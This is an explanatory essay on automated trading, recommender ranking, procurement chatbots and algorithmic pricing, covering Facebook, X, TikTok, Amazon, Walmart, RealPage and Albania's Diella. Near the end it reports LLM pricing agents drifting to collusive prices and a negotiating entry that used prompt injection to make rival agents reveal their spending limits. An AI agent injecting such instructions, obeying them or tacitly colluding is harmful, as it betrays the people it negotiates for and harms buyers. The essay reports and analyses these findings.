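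An example much simpler than their model shows where the extra profit comes from. Two traders know that a share is worth $12 more than its current price. Every 1,000 shares they buy push the price up by $1. If each trader does the best it can given what the other does, both buy 4,000 shares. The price rises by $8, so each gains $4 a share, or $16,000. If both buy only 3,000, the price rises by $6 and each makes $18,000. The investors who sell to them get less, and the market price ends up further from what the share is worth.

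Holding back is hard to sustain, because either trader could make $20,250 by buying 4,500 shares while the other keeps to 3,000. That is a one-time gain of $2,250 over holding back. But if the other trader responds by returning to full competition, the cheater earns $2,000 less in every later round, so two rounds of punishment outweigh the gain. Programs that respond to past prices can learn this pattern from profits and losses alone.

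The simulated traders used *Q-learning*, as Yang (2025), in discussion slides on *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, notes. Such a program keeps a score for each action in each situation and updates it after every trade:

new score = (1 − *a*) × old score + *a* × (profit + *d* × best score in the next situation).

Here *a* sets how quickly the program learns, and *d* sets how much weight it gives future profits. The program mostly takes the action with the highest score and occasionally tries others.

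In an earlier version of the study, Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2023) identify two routes to the extra profit: the threat of punishment just described, and biased learning, which involves no threat. A program may try a large order when other investors' trades happen to move the price against it. The large order then gets a poor score and the program rarely tries it again, so the score stays low even though the loss was bad luck. If every program drops large orders this way, they all trade cautiously and all profit.

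The financial writer Aaron Brown (2025) objected in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work* that collusion means a secret agreement, so there can be none where nobody agreed to anything. He has a point about the word, which matters because competition law generally looks for an agreement. But the investors on the other side of these trades lose the same money whether or not anyone agreed. A better reason for caution is that the result comes from simulations, and Yang stresses that it describes programs whose learning has settled. Real trading firms keep changing their programs, and new rivals can enter. Economists have found similar behavior among programs that set shop prices, for which there is more evidence from real markets.

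If learning traders do behave this way in practice, limits on order size will not help, because programs that hold back from competing place smaller orders than programs that compete. Each firm sets its program the goal of making a profit, so a reviewer of one firm's code would find no instruction to collude.

### Language models and a shared risk platform

Language models are too slow for market making, because even a quick answer takes far longer than a firm can safely leave a price quote unchanged. They are more useful in the research that precedes trading, where they can read company reports, write code, and propose trading rules to test on past data. The London fund manager Man Group has described a research system of this kind, which it calls AlphaGPT.

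People cannot review the individual decisions, but they can take days to review a proposed rule. That review is difficult because worthless rules can perform well by luck. Suppose a model proposes 1,000 worthless rules, and the firm keeps those whose results would occur by luck only one time in 20. About 50 will pass. A committee that looks only at those 50 will see impressive records with plausible explanations. It has formal authority over which rules go live, but it cannot judge them properly unless it also knows how many failed.

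Firms can also come to depend on the same source for the loss estimates they compare with their limits. BlackRock, the world's largest asset manager, sells a platform called Aladdin to other asset managers, insurers and pension funds, including some competitors. Aladdin tracks what a client owns, estimates how much the holdings would lose if, say, interest rates rose, and sends orders to the market. Clients choose their own investments and set their own limits, but many compare those limits with Aladdin's estimates.

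In a hypothetical case, 100 insurers each cap their estimated loss from a rise in interest rates at 8 percent. A revision to the risk model raises the estimate for a common type of bond, and the estimated losses at 60 of the insurers go from 7.5 to 8.5 percent overnight. The investment committee at each of the 60 decides to sell some of these bonds. No committee has exceeded its authority, and BlackRock has not told anyone to sell, but all 60 insurers sell in the same week. The result resembles that of portfolio insurance, except that the sellers share a risk estimate instead of a formula.

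This danger is hypothetical, and several things reduce it. Aladdin's clients own different assets, can change many of the assumptions, and may check the results against other models. A shared platform can also be more accurate than what a small pension fund could build for itself. But leaving it is difficult, because a client would have to move its records, risk reports and order handling at the same time. An insurer can overrule an estimate for one portfolio within days, while replacing the system may take years. Government offices now risk the same kind of dependence on AI suppliers.

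## Recommendation systems, 2006 to now

A social media company can change what hundreds of millions of people see by editing its *recommender system*, the program that chooses and orders the items shown to each user. Facebook launched its News Feed in 2006. Twitter originally showed people posts from the accounts they followed, newest first, but in 2016 it began using machine learning to order them by predicted relevance, according to *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (2021).

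Recommendation systems, like market making, involve too many decisions for people to make one by one. If 300 million people each look at 100 posts a day, there are 30 billion places to fill. A program chooses the posts, and staff control the result by deciding what the program should predict and how much each prediction counts.

### How a ranking works

The program first gathers candidates, perhaps 1,000 recent posts from friends, followed accounts, and strangers whose posts similar people enjoyed. For each one, a learned model estimates the probability that this user will like it, comment on it or share it. The program multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results:

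score = sum of (weight × predicted probability).

The recommendation system then sorts the posts by score. Staff can also set limits, for example by excluding posts that break the platform's rules or lowering the scores of posts they want fewer people to see.

Suppose a user has a 10 percent chance of liking post A and a 1 percent chance of commenting on it. For post B, the chances are 4 percent and 3 percent. If likes and comments both have a weight of 1, A scores 0.11 and B scores 0.07, so A goes on top. If a small team raises the weight on comments to 5, A scores 0.15 and B scores 0.19, so B goes on top. The order flips once a comment counts for more than three likes. Changing that one weight reorders everybody else's feed too.

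Engineers can check the predictions against what users actually do, but they can't use data to set the weights, such as how many likes a comment is worth, until somebody has decided what the feed is for. They can test which weights keep people on the app longest, but choosing weights that way means someone has made time on the app the goal. People also adjust what they post in response to the weights. If comments count five times as much as likes, they have a reason to write posts that others will argue with.

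### Facebook's 2018 change

In 2017 Facebook's managers worried that people were interacting less on the site. Internal documents described in CNN Business' *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs* show that the company drew up a plan that December and launched it early in 2018. The plan refocused the News Feed on a new measure, *meaningful social interactions* (MSI). MSI gave different point values to likes, comments and replies to event invitations, and took account of how the people involved knew each other.

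Chief executive Mark Zuckerberg gave a warmer reason in public, saying the measure would help prioritize "personal connection", according to Gizmodo's introduction to a set of the disclosed documents. Both reasons may have been sincere, but they lead to different decisions if a change makes people interact more and enjoy it less.

Users had some influence on the weights. Facebook surveyed more than 69,000 people in five countries about which kinds of feedback they found meaningful, according to a report carried by the California television station KEYT. Respondents cared more about whom they interacted with than about the type of interaction, and the company used this finding to adjust how much relationships counted. But Facebook wrote the questions and decided how to use the answers.

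Publishers soon noticed the change. BuzzFeed, which specialized in shareable posts, had a hit in 2018 with a list of things "almost all white people" are supposedly guilty of saying. It drew 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many of them from people attacking BuzzFeed or arguing with each other about race. Its chief executive, Jonah Peretti, complained to Facebook in an email quoted by The Wall Street Journal (2021). He blamed the MSI overhaul and said that BuzzFeed's news videos and its articles on self-care and animals had trouble reaching people. The newspaper pointed out that Peretti had a commercial interest. But because angry comments still count as comments, a publisher that depends on Facebook for readers has a reason to produce more posts that provoke them.

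Facebook's own researchers came to a similar view. In memos quoted by the Columbia Journalism Review, they wrote that the company's approach had "unhealthy side effects" on politics and news, and that misinformation, toxicity and violent content were unusually common among reshared posts. They worked on several possible fixes, but Zuckerberg resisted many of them because he worried that people would use the platform less.

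The Wall Street Journal's *Facebook Executives Shut Down Efforts to Make the Site Less Divisive* (2020) reports that Zuckerberg and other senior executives largely shelved internal research on the site's divisiveness and weakened or blocked attempts to apply it. Joel Kaplan, the policy chief, had a central role in vetting the proposals and called efforts to make conversations more civil "paternalistic". He had a point, since a team that demotes uncivil posts is making a choice for users who never asked it to, but so was the team that decided how much a comment counted in ranking.

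Zuckerberg's researchers were better informed than he was, but he and they disagreed about how much engagement to give up. He therefore had less reason to defer to them than the superior does in Aghion and Tirole's model, and he used his formal authority instead. Few users would have known that there was a decision to make.

Facebook disputed this account. Monika Bickert, its head of global policy management, said, "we do not and we have not prioritized engagement over safety", as Fortune (2021) reported. The company also argued that partisan divisions had other, older causes, according to Fox Business' *Facebook defends 2018 algorithm changes, blames 'partisan divisions' on history*. The leaked memos are good evidence of what staff believed and what executives turned down, but much weaker evidence of the effect on society, because a newspaper's selection of memos is not a controlled comparison.

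Later data suggest that such changes may affect the amount of politics in a feed less than expected. *Demographic Divides in Political Content Exposure on Facebook* (2026) examines three changes that moved the ranking toward personal and conversational posts, including a 2021 update meant to reduce political and civic news. It compares how much political content people saw after each change with a forecast of how much they would have seen without it. The two amounts differed by less than 1 percent over periods of up to four years. The comparison covers only the amount of political content, so the posts could have become angrier without affecting the result.

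### Do feeds change political opinions?

After Twitter introduced its ranking algorithm, it kept nearly 2 million daily active accounts on a chronological feed. The company's researchers used these accounts as a comparison group to measure *amplification*, the extra reach that the ranking gives to a post. In six of the seven countries they studied, the ranking amplified politicians of the mainstream right more than politicians of the mainstream left. The study took place before Elon Musk bought Twitter in 2022 and later renamed it X, so the tilt toward the right can't have started with him.

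Researchers outside a company usually have no control group. *Political Biases on X before the 2025 German Federal Election* (2025) compares how often 436 members of eight German parties posted with how often they appeared in the default feed. The far-right AfD appeared more than any other party. The researchers thought that likes and reposts, which the ranking rewards, explained only part of the difference, but they could not identify the other causes from outside X.

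For several years, none of this seemed to change people's minds. During the 2020 US election, academics worked with Meta, Facebook's parent company, to replace the ranked feeds of some Facebook and Instagram users with chronological ones. They published the results in 2023. According to *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026), these users saw a substantially different mix of political content and engaged less with the platforms, but their polarization and political attitudes did not detectably change. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues argue that the study tested the effect of turning the algorithm off but not of turning it on, and that turning it off may do nothing if it has already had its effect.

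Gauthier and colleagues therefore tested both directions, without X's cooperation. In the summer of 2023 they paid American users to stay on either the algorithmic or the chronological feed, assigned at random, for about seven weeks. About three quarters of the 4,965 people who finished had been using the algorithmic feed, which is the default. The table gives the effect of switching feeds, in percentage points, compared with staying on the old one.

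| Outcome | Algorithm turned on | Algorithm turned off |
|---|---|---|
| Prioritizes issues important to Republicans | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Considers the investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Has no positive view of Ukraine's President Zelensky | +7.4 | −0.8 |
| Follows a conservative account | +3.7 | +0.2 |

All four effects of turning the algorithm on are statistically significant, and none of the effects of turning it off are. Across all the questions on policy and current events combined, turning it on moved people 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. That is a small shift for any one person, but it happened in only seven weeks.

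The accounts people follow probably explain much of the asymmetry. The algorithmic feed contained more posts by political activists than the chronological feed did, and far fewer by news organizations (11 percent of posts, compared with 27 percent). People who were switched to the algorithmic feed began following conservative activists. Those accounts would have stayed in their feeds even if they had later gone back to chronological order, so turning off the ranking does not undo its effects.

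The whole effect comes from about 1,200 people who had earlier deliberately chosen a chronological feed, and they may differ from other users in ways a survey doesn't capture. The shift was also concentrated among Republicans and Independents. X can change its ranking at any time, so a result from 2023 may not describe the feed in 2026.

Turning the algorithm on or off did not change *affective polarization*, the dislike people feel for supporters of the other party. This agrees with the Meta study, but *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024) found that reordering posts did change how people felt about the other party. The researchers used a browser extension to reorder users' X feeds for ten days, again without needing X's permission. In one experiment, with 727 participants, they moved posts that expressed partisan hostility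 or antidemocratic attitudes, about a tenth of the feed, down for some people and compared them with a control group. In the other, with 529 participants, they moved such posts up instead.

The two results may be compatible. Switching to another feed changes many things at once, including the amount of entertainment and news, and their effects may partly cancel out. The extension moved only the hostile posts. If this explanation is right, a platform could reduce hostility with a fairly narrow adjustment. But part of the reranking study's evidence came from questions asked in the feed during the experiment, and feelings measured that way may fade.

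### European rules for recommenders

The European Union's Digital Services Act lets companies set the weights in their recommenders. It requires large platforms to explain the main factors those recommenders use, to offer at least one feed that doesn't rely on a profile of the user, and to assess and reduce the risks their services create. The European Commission can fine a platform up to 6 percent of its worldwide annual turnover.

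The Commission issued the first fine, €120 million, against X in December 2025 for its paid "verified" checkmarks, its inadequate archive of advertisements, and its refusal to give researchers access to public data (Jahangir, 2025, *Brussels Fines Musk’s X €120M, Firing Shot in Transatlantic Tech Showdown*). The fine did not concern X's ranking, and investigations into its algorithms were still open. The finding on researchers matters for ranking, though, because audits like the German one depend on such access.

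The Commission did not publish its decision, but a US congressional committee released it the following month. *What the EU's X Decision Reveals About How the DSA Is Enforced* (Fabbri, 2026) reports that X gave paying subscribers' replies more visibility, with higher-paying subscribers getting more, which amounts to adding points for money in the formula. It also reports that the Commission addressed the decision to Musk personally, along with three of his companies, because as majority shareholder he had decisive influence over them.

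The European Commission has looked further into the design of TikTok, the short-video app from the Chinese company ByteDance. Its *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (February 2026) lists the personalized recommender as part of that design, along with endless scrolling, automatic play and notifications. TikTok called the findings "categorically false", according to Computer Weekly's *European Commission*.

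On 6 November 2026 the Commission published a second preliminary finding, this time about TikTok's "For You" feed itself. The Commission was concerned about "rabbit holes", in which someone who watches a few videos about weight loss or sadness gets more and more of them. According to Qazinform's *TikTok accused of trapping users in harmful content loops* (2026), the Commission wants TikTok to give more weight to users' stated preferences and stop using viewing time as a signal.

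That would amount to a regulator setting one of the weights to zero. The Commission's reason is that the "Not interested" button may not work. Suppose each tap on the button takes 1 point off similar videos, while a prediction that the user will watch to the end adds 3. The user has formally overridden the recommender but keeps getting similar videos. But most people rarely press any button, and viewing time is often the best clue to what they enjoy. A feed that ignored viewing time might be duller for them, and they would have had no say in that change either.

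TikTok rejected these findings too, telling Reuters they were "fundamentally inaccurate" (Cybernews, *EU finds TikTok's recommendation algorithm in breach of DSA*). TikTok can contest them before the Commission makes a final decision.

In 2021 TikTok announced that it was testing ways to avoid recommending clusters of similar videos that might be harmful when watched repeatedly. A letter from US Senator Blackburn's office (2026), also signed by Senator Richard Blumenthal, cites a Bloomberg report that TikTok withheld this safeguard from about 10 percent of its American users, some 15 million people including minors, to use them as a control group. The senators accept that companies commonly test whether features work, but they object that TikTok seemed preoccupied with whether the safeguard would reduce engagement. If these allegations are right, staff had switched off an operating limit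 for millions of people who had no way of knowing it.

### TikTok's American recommender

In April 2024 Congress passed a law that required ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business or see the app banned, partly out of fear that the Chinese government could use the app's recommendations to influence Americans. The law also prohibited any continuing "operational relationship" between ByteDance and the new owner.

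After several postponements by President Trump, TikTok USDS Joint Venture took over in January 2026. The software company Oracle and the investment firms Silver Lake and MGX own 15 percent each, and ByteDance keeps 19.9 percent. Affiliates of ByteDance's existing investors hold another 30.1 percent, according to Leerssen (2026), in *Should Europe Replicate the US TikTok Deal?*. According to Silver Lake's press release, *TikTok USDS Joint Venture LLC Established in Compliance with U.S. Regulatory Requirements*, the venture has authority over content moderation and will retrain, test and update the algorithm on American users' data, inside Oracle's cloud. The venture runs the ranking, but TikTok's global business keeps advertising and online shopping, and so has the most direct financial interest in how long people watch.

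The venture licenses the algorithm from ByteDance, and its independence depends heavily on the terms. According to the legal website Lawfare, a license that hands over all the source code once would let the American company run and modify the algorithm alone, but one that leaves the company relying on ByteDance's code would almost certainly break the law.

In May 2026, Senator Edward Markey asked the venture for the license and many other details. Markey (2026) pointed out that inspecting the code is a weak safeguard. TikTok's algorithms contain an estimated two billion lines of code, and Oracle once estimated that a review would take three years. Reviewers would then have to tell commercial adjustments from political ones, and a slightly higher weight on some kinds of video looks much the same in either case. If ByteDance issued an urgent security update, the venture would also have to choose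 between installing it without review and leaving users exposed.

Retraining may be a better safeguard, because a model that learns from scratch on American data bases its predictions on those data. But Markey noted that the venture had not explained whether it would retrain the whole recommender or only parts. Retraining changes the predicted probabilities in the ranking formula, but it could leave the weights as ByteDance's engineers set them.

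In July 2026 the Department of Justice (2026) concluded that the venture "functions independently of ByteDance" and had revised the algorithm. Its opinion addressed whether federal employees could use TikTok on government devices, and the following month *Rescission of M-23-13* (Vought, 2026) lifted the ban on that use. The opinion came from the same administration that had approved the deal, so it is not an independent check.

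Investors in TikTok's competitors have sued over the deal, claiming in *Tan v. Trump Motion to Amend* (2026) that it lets ByteDance continue to push propaganda to Americans and take their data. A former employee asked to join the case. In October, Politico reported that TikTok's American staff still worked regularly with ByteDance's international teams on new features and moderation, using ByteDance's messaging software. menow.fr's *TikTok vendu aux Américains* (2026) notes that the report offered no proof that Chinese authorities controlled the recommendations.

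By late November 2026 the venture still depended on ByteDance's license, and Leerssen wrote that key details remained undisclosed. Americans hold most of the shares and board seats, and the venture is formally in charge of the recommender. It is hard to judge whether the venture has real authority over the ranking without knowing who can change the weights and whose code they run on.

Some European politicians want a similar deal anyway. On 18 November Germany and Austria announced an attempt to buy TikTok's European business, and Germany's culture minister spoke of a consortium investing about €25 billion for 75 to 80 percent of the shares. TikTok called the plan "nonsense". Europe has no law that could force a sale, and the two governments have not made clear whether the purchase would include the recommender.

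## Machines that buy, negotiate and set prices, 2012 to now

Amazon predicts what customers will order so that it can put the goods in a nearby warehouse before anyone buys them. In the early 2010s, employees called vendor managers still did much of this forecasting by hand. The manager for a detergent brand, for example, worked out how much each warehouse needed and when, negotiated the price with the brand, and placed the orders.

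### Hands off the Wheel

Amazon's senior leaders began to ask in 2012 whether people needed to do this work, according to TheWrap's *How Amazon Uses AI to Automate Work at Its Corporate Headquarters*, an excerpt from a book by the journalist Alex Kantrowitz. Ralf Herbrich, who became director of machine learning that November, first tried textbook methods. They worked for perhaps 1,000 of Amazon's 20 million products, those that sold in large numbers, but failed for products that sold only occasionally. His team tested each new formula by simulating the previous year's orders and comparing them with what the staff had ordered.

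Once the forecasts were good enough, Amazon displayed them in the ordering tools of its vendor managers, who still made the decisions. In 2015 the company renamed the project Hands off the Wheel, and senior managers soon set high targets for the share of retail decisions that the software should make alone.

Vendor managers could still override the software's forecasts, but doing so became harder. At first, a manager who heard from a brand about a coming advertising campaign could increase the order without giving a reason. The Los Angeles Times' *Amazon began automating warehouses a while ago* (2018) reports that managers later had to justify such changes, and in some cases the head of the product category had to approve them. Managers who accepted the forecast didn't have to explain their decision. A low rate of overrides can mean that the forecasts are good, but once managers have a target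 for it, it can also mean that staff have stopped objecting. Elaine Kwon, a vendor manager until 2016, thought the software was better at the job than the managers. Amazon doesn't seem to have published a comparison of the two.

The remaining vendor managers became more like auditors. When the system kept missing the demand for white socks, which should be easy to forecast, Herbrich ordered a review of its data. Amazon had 58,000 color categories, many of them misspellings, and the forecasts recovered once staff standardized them. This fixed the forecasts for all orders of socks, whereas an override would have fixed only one order. The people who still had influence were therefore mostly those who could change the data or the model.

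Many others left the role. TheWrap's *Instead of mass firings, the company assigned displaced workers*, from the same book, quotes a former employee who knew of product categories that went from 12 people to three in two years. Nearly everyone he had known in retail had become a product manager or program manager, jobs that involve developing new services. Amazon gives the same account on its website, saying the purpose was to reassign people, not to eliminate jobs. The evidence comes mainly from interviews and LinkedIn profiles, which are more likely to include people who found good new jobs. Amazon also had a rare round of layoffs in 2018.

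### Suppliers with nobody to call

Around 2016 Amazon automated its negotiations over "lightning deals", brief sales that move a lot of stock. After that, a handbag maker logged into a portal to propose a deal instead of calling its vendor manager at Amazon. The portal determined whether Amazon would accept the offer and how many bags it would buy.

The handbag maker could no longer supply facts missing from Amazon's data, such as a celebrity's plan to carry the bag the next month, and had no one to explain a refusal. This mattered in March 2019, when Amazon stopped sending routine orders to thousands of suppliers. One of them, who had sold to Amazon for five years, asked why and received a canned reply with no information about his standing, the Los Angeles Times (2019) reported. Many suppliers already had goods on the way because they order from factories months ahead.

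Modern Retail's *Seeking more control over brands, Amazon pulls the plug* (2019) found that the affected companies sold $10 million or less a year on Amazon and had no assigned vendor manager. Orders resumed weeks later, and Amazon suggested that it had been looking for counterfeits, according to SupplyChainBrain's *Amazon Is Poised to Unleash a Long-Feared Purge of Small Suppliers* (2019). No report shows that software chose to stop the orders. An executive more likely made that decision, which the ordering system could apply to thousands of companies without anyone having to deal with them in person.

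*Amazon Annual Vendor Negotiation*, a post on the consultancy Reason Automation's blog, describes Amazon's pricing and ordering in 2026 as completely automated. That leaves vendor managers with few options, one of which is to hide an unprofitable product from shoppers. People still negotiate the terms of larger accounts. In January 2026 Amazon was asking suppliers for discounts of up to 30 percent because of tariffs, and brands hired consultants to negotiate for them, according to a Financial Times report cited in PYMNTS's *Amazon Seeks Supplier Discounts Amid Ongoing Tariff Fight*. Some former vendor managers, including Kwon, now sell this kind of help.

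### How Walmart's chatbot bargains

Nobody at Walmart had time to negotiate with its smallest suppliers, so the company offered them standard terms to accept or refuse. It now bargains with many of them through a chatbot from Pactum.

Kahn (2021) reports in *This A.I. startup is saving Walmart and other big companies millions* that the customer prepares by picking a group of suppliers whose contracts are too small to deserve a buyer's attention. Its staff then work with Pactum's negotiation experts to set targets for price, delivery, payment dates and quality guarantees. They also state which of these they would trade for which, and what limits the software may not cross. In the chat, the software asks questions that reveal the supplier's preferences and sometimes repeats the supplier's own words back, a technique Pactum's founder learned from a former FBI negotiator. If the two sides reach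 terms within the limits, the software can close the deal. Anything outside them goes to the customer's staff, according to Pactum's *Capture savings*.

The trade-offs matter because the same term can be worth different amounts to each side. Suppose a company sells Walmart $100,000 worth of shopping carts and Walmart would like to pay 20 days later. If Walmart can borrow at 4 percent a year, the delay is worth about $220 to it. A small supplier that borrows at 10 percent loses about $550. Both would be better off with a $400 price cut instead of the delay, and the chatbot can discover this by asking the supplier to choose between the two. The supplier would prefer to grant neither, but whoever set up the negotiation decided whether it could.

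Walmart tested the system in Canada on suppliers of goods and services it uses but doesn't resell, such as carts and fleet services. ASCM's *AI Powers Procurement at Walmart* reports that it reached agreement with 64 percent of the participating suppliers, against a goal of 20 percent. Agreements took 11 days on average, saved Walmart 1.5 percent, and extended the average payment term to 35 days. ProcureCon Supply Chain gives the 64 percent as a share of the 100 suppliers Walmart invited, so it is unclear whether 64 signed or somewhat fewer.

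These results first appeared in *How Walmart Automated Supplier Negotiations*, a 2022 *Harvard Business Review* article co-written by Walmart executive Michael DeWitt. Later, more favorable figures (agreement with 68 percent of suppliers and savings of 3 percent) come from a Pactum press release, as PYMNTS's *Walmart Reportedly Finds 75% of Vendors Prefer Negotiating With Chatbot* notes. Neither set of figures includes a comparison group. Some suppliers might have conceded as much if they had received the same offer by email, because few small companies want to refuse Walmart.

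The surveys of suppliers have a similar weakness, because suppliers have some reason to give favorable answers about their largest customer. Pactum says that 82 percent of suppliers in one Walmart campaign preferred its software to a human negotiator. That preference may still be real, since many of these suppliers would otherwise not have negotiated at all.

Pactum's fees also favor small savings on many contracts. In 2021 buyers could pay $120,000 a year for a license plus $600 to $6,500 for each successful negotiation. At savings of 1.5 percent, even the $600 fee pays for itself only on contracts above $40,000. Under the other option, Pactum received 25 percent of the first year's gains, with the license fee deducted from its share. The buyer pays under both options, and Pactum earns more for each deal under the first and for larger gains under the second. A human purchasing manager can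 have mixed loyalties, whereas a supplier can't get better terms from the chatbot through dinners or golf, as Kahn points out.

### Public tenders and Albania's Diella

A buyer that nobody can win over with personal favors is even more attractive to governments, which lose a lot of money to rigged tenders. Most of their anti-corruption tools look for suspicious tenders and leave the award to people. Brazil's comptroller general built one called Alice to detect fraud and manage risk in real time (Brojka, 2026, *AI in Public Procurement in Albania*). It checks tender documents and alerts auditors, who can intervene before the government spends the money.

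In Ukraine, the anti-corruption group Transparency International runs Dozorro, which monitors tenders on the state's purchasing platform, ProZorro. In 2018 Dozorro's developers asked about 20 experts to judge some 3,500 tenders and trained a model on their answers. Civic groups look into the tenders the model flags and can file complaints, but they cannot cancel a tender.

When rigged tenders are rare, even a fairly accurate tool can flag mostly honest ones, which is a good reason for people to review the flags before acting on them. Suppose 200 of 10,000 tenders are rigged, and a tool catches 80 percent of those while wrongly flagging 5 percent of the honest ones. It flags 160 rigged tenders and 490 honest ones, so about three out of four flags are false alarms. The flags still help an auditor, who would otherwise have to search all 10,000 tenders. But automatically canceling every flagged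 tender would mostly punish honest officials and bidders.

In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, appointed Diella, a computer-generated woman in traditional dress, as a "minister". Its main function would be to manage and award all public contracts and make the process "100% free of corruption", according to MercoPress' *Albania appoints AI minister to handle tenders* (2025).

Diella's known functions are modest. It began as a chatbot that helped people use e-Albania, the government's online portal. The National Agency for Information Society, known as AKSHI, built and runs it with technology from Microsoft and OpenAI, and the "minister" has no staff or budget of its own. ABC Color's *Diella, la "ministra" de IA contra la corrupción* (2026) reports on an investigation by the Balkan Investigative Reporting Network, which found after almost a year that Diella's role in tenders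 was still unclear. The head of the procurement agency told the network that the project was in development and that officials had only just finished the technical specifications. Brojka had concluded in May that AKSHI would buy a different system for procurement.

In a 2026 speech presenting a new model of central purchasing, Rama said that the government was ready to start building the system. Diella was "being prepared" to help with every stage, and companies would no longer have to collect paperwork for a bid because the system would draw on more than 40 public registers. People would still make the decisions, according to the government's own account, the Media and Information Agency's *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar*. Albeu's *After “Diella,” “Gjoni” is created* reports that Rama also announced a second system, Gjoni, and promised that losing bidders would be able to check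 every page by hand. None of these accounts identifies a contract that Diella has awarded.

Prosecutors have accused AKSHI officials of rigging tenders for a criminal group in return for bribes, and AKSHI's director is under house arrest. ABC Color found no sign that anyone had used Diella to do this. But even when a program can't take bribes, the people who write the specifications and choose its data still can. Brojka says a model trained on past tenders could also learn to favor companies that won them corruptly, and would make that favoritism look legitimate.

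Responsibility for a bad award is also unclear. Albania changed its procurement law in 2024 to allow AI in drafting tenders, running auctions, handling complaints and monitoring contracts, but did not state which institution is liable for errors. The opposition has taken the question to the Constitutional Court. Rama's reform also assigns a central purchasing body to plan and run tenders for ministries, which would centralize purchasing even if Diella is never used to evaluate bids.

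### Prices that rise without an agreement

Sellers also use programs to set prices. An earlier experiment with ordinary goods parallels the one in which simulated traders learned to hold back their orders. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) had two Q-learning programs sell competing products. Each program could choose among 15 prices and was given only the prices both had charged in the previous round. Those prices could form 225 pairs, so each program had to learn 3,375 scores, one for each of its 15 choices after each pair.

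The programs could not communicate and had no instructions to cooperate. They typically earned profits 70 to 90 percent of the way from the competitive level to what a single monopolist would earn. To find out why, the economists forced one program to cut its price for a round. The other cut its price in response, and over the next several rounds both prices returned to roughly their earlier levels. As with the simulated traders, the threat of punishment kept both programs from undercutting.

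Learning this took an average of about 850,000 rounds, which would take eight years if two real shops changed prices every five minutes. A company could train its program in a simulation first, but its real competitors may not behave like the simulated ones.

A simpler program can have much the same effect without learning anything, as Zach Brown and Alexander MacKay showed in *Competition in Pricing Algorithms* (2023). Suppose a petrol station's software matches any nearby price cut within five minutes. A rival that cuts its price by 2 cents wins almost no customers before the match and earns 2 cents less on every liter afterwards, so it soon learns not to cut its price. The manager who bought the software may have wanted only to avoid losing customers.

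Petrol stations also provide the best-known evidence from a real market. German stations must report their price changes to a public authority, and pricing software became widely available to them around 2017. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, didn't know which stations had bought the software, so they inferred adoption from sudden changes in behavior, such as a station starting to change its prices more often and respond to rivals faster.

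Stations with no nearby competitor did not raise their margins after adopting the software. If it had only predicted demand better, they should have gained too. Where two stations competed, margins stayed the same if one adopted and rose if both did. A 2020 version of the study put that rise at 28 percent, or a little over 2 cents on a margin of 8 cents a liter. Margins began to rise only about a year after both stations had adopted, so the programs may have needed time to learn. The study had to infer which stations adopted, and some of those inferences could be wrong. Stations that buy software may also differ from others in other ways. The economists tried to correct for this using the decisions of each brand's headquarters, which individual stations don't control.

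### RealPage

Many American landlords used the same program, so they didn't need separate programs to learn about each other. The program, sold by the Texas company RealPage, recommends a rent for each apartment. Landlords gave it the rents on their signed leases, which competitors can't normally see, and it used them in recommending rents to other landlords nearby.

A landlord who raises rents alone loses tenants to the building next door. For example, a landlord who lets 97 of his 100 apartments at $1,500 a month earns $145,500. If he alone raises the rent to $1,600, he may keep only 85 tenants and earn $136,000. If the neighbors raise theirs too, he may keep 93 and earn $148,800. He therefore has reason to raise the rent only if he expects the others to follow.

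The US Justice Department and eight states sued RealPage in August 2024, alleging that it let landlords share confidential data and align their rents, and that it pushed them to accept its recommendations. RealPage replied that landlords were free to reject any price, which was formally true. However, its software had an "auto-accept" setting that adopted recommendations without review, and its advisers discussed rejected prices with landlords' staff, who had to give reasons. Amazon's vendor managers had faced a similar requirement, but from their own employer.

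RealPage agreed to settle in November 2025, without a fine or an admission of wrongdoing. Under the terms, its software may no longer use competitors' confidential data when it recommends a rent. The company may train its models on that data only if the data is at least a year old, and it must change features that held back price cuts. A court-appointed monitor is to check compliance. More than two dozen landlords had already agreed to pay over $141 million to settle tenants' lawsuits.

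The settlement removes a shared source of information. It would not change pricing at the German petrol stations, where each company could run its own software on public prices and competition authorities would find no data sharing to prohibit.

### Agents that negotiate with agents

Language models set prices from written instructions. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) tested pricing agents built on OpenAI's GPT-4 in a simulated market. The agents reached prices above the competitive level far faster than Q-learning programs do. None of the prompts mentioned collusion, but changing a few innocent-looking phrases in them noticeably changed the prices. A pricing manager could therefore raise prices by rewording a sentence, perhaps without realizing it.

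The wording of an agent's instructions also affects negotiations. Researchers at MIT and Johns Hopkins ran a competition in which people from more than 40 countries wrote instructions for negotiating agents, which bargained with each other more than 180,000 times. Warm agents consistently did better than cold ones, according to PYMNTS's *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can’t* (2026). Opponents often walked away from an agent whose instructions put winning above fairness. The overall winner reasoned in writing before each of its nearly 400 negotiations.

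Another strong entry, "Inject+Voss", got opposing agents to reveal their private positions by inserting instructions in its messages. This is a serious problem for anyone who writes a spending limit into a prompt. If the hospital's purchasing agent discloses that it is allowed to pay up to $500, a seller will ask for $499. The hospital can instead enforce the limit in its ordering system and give the agent only a lower target, so that the agent has no secret ceiling to disclose, but the agent may then miss a fair deal at $480 because the price is above its target.

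The quality of the model also matters. In late 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, ran an experiment called Project Deal, in which Claude agents bought and sold personal belongings for 69 of its employees. Each employee had a budget of $100, and the agents closed 186 deals worth a little over $4,000. Some employees had a stronger model and some a weaker one. The stronger model got better prices both as a buyer and as a seller, but people with the weaker one rated their deals about as fair as the others did. Instructions to bargain hard made little difference. This seems to contradict the competition's results, though people who enter a competition presumably put more work into their instructions than employees selling their belongings. The experiment was small, and its participants worked for the company whose models it tested.

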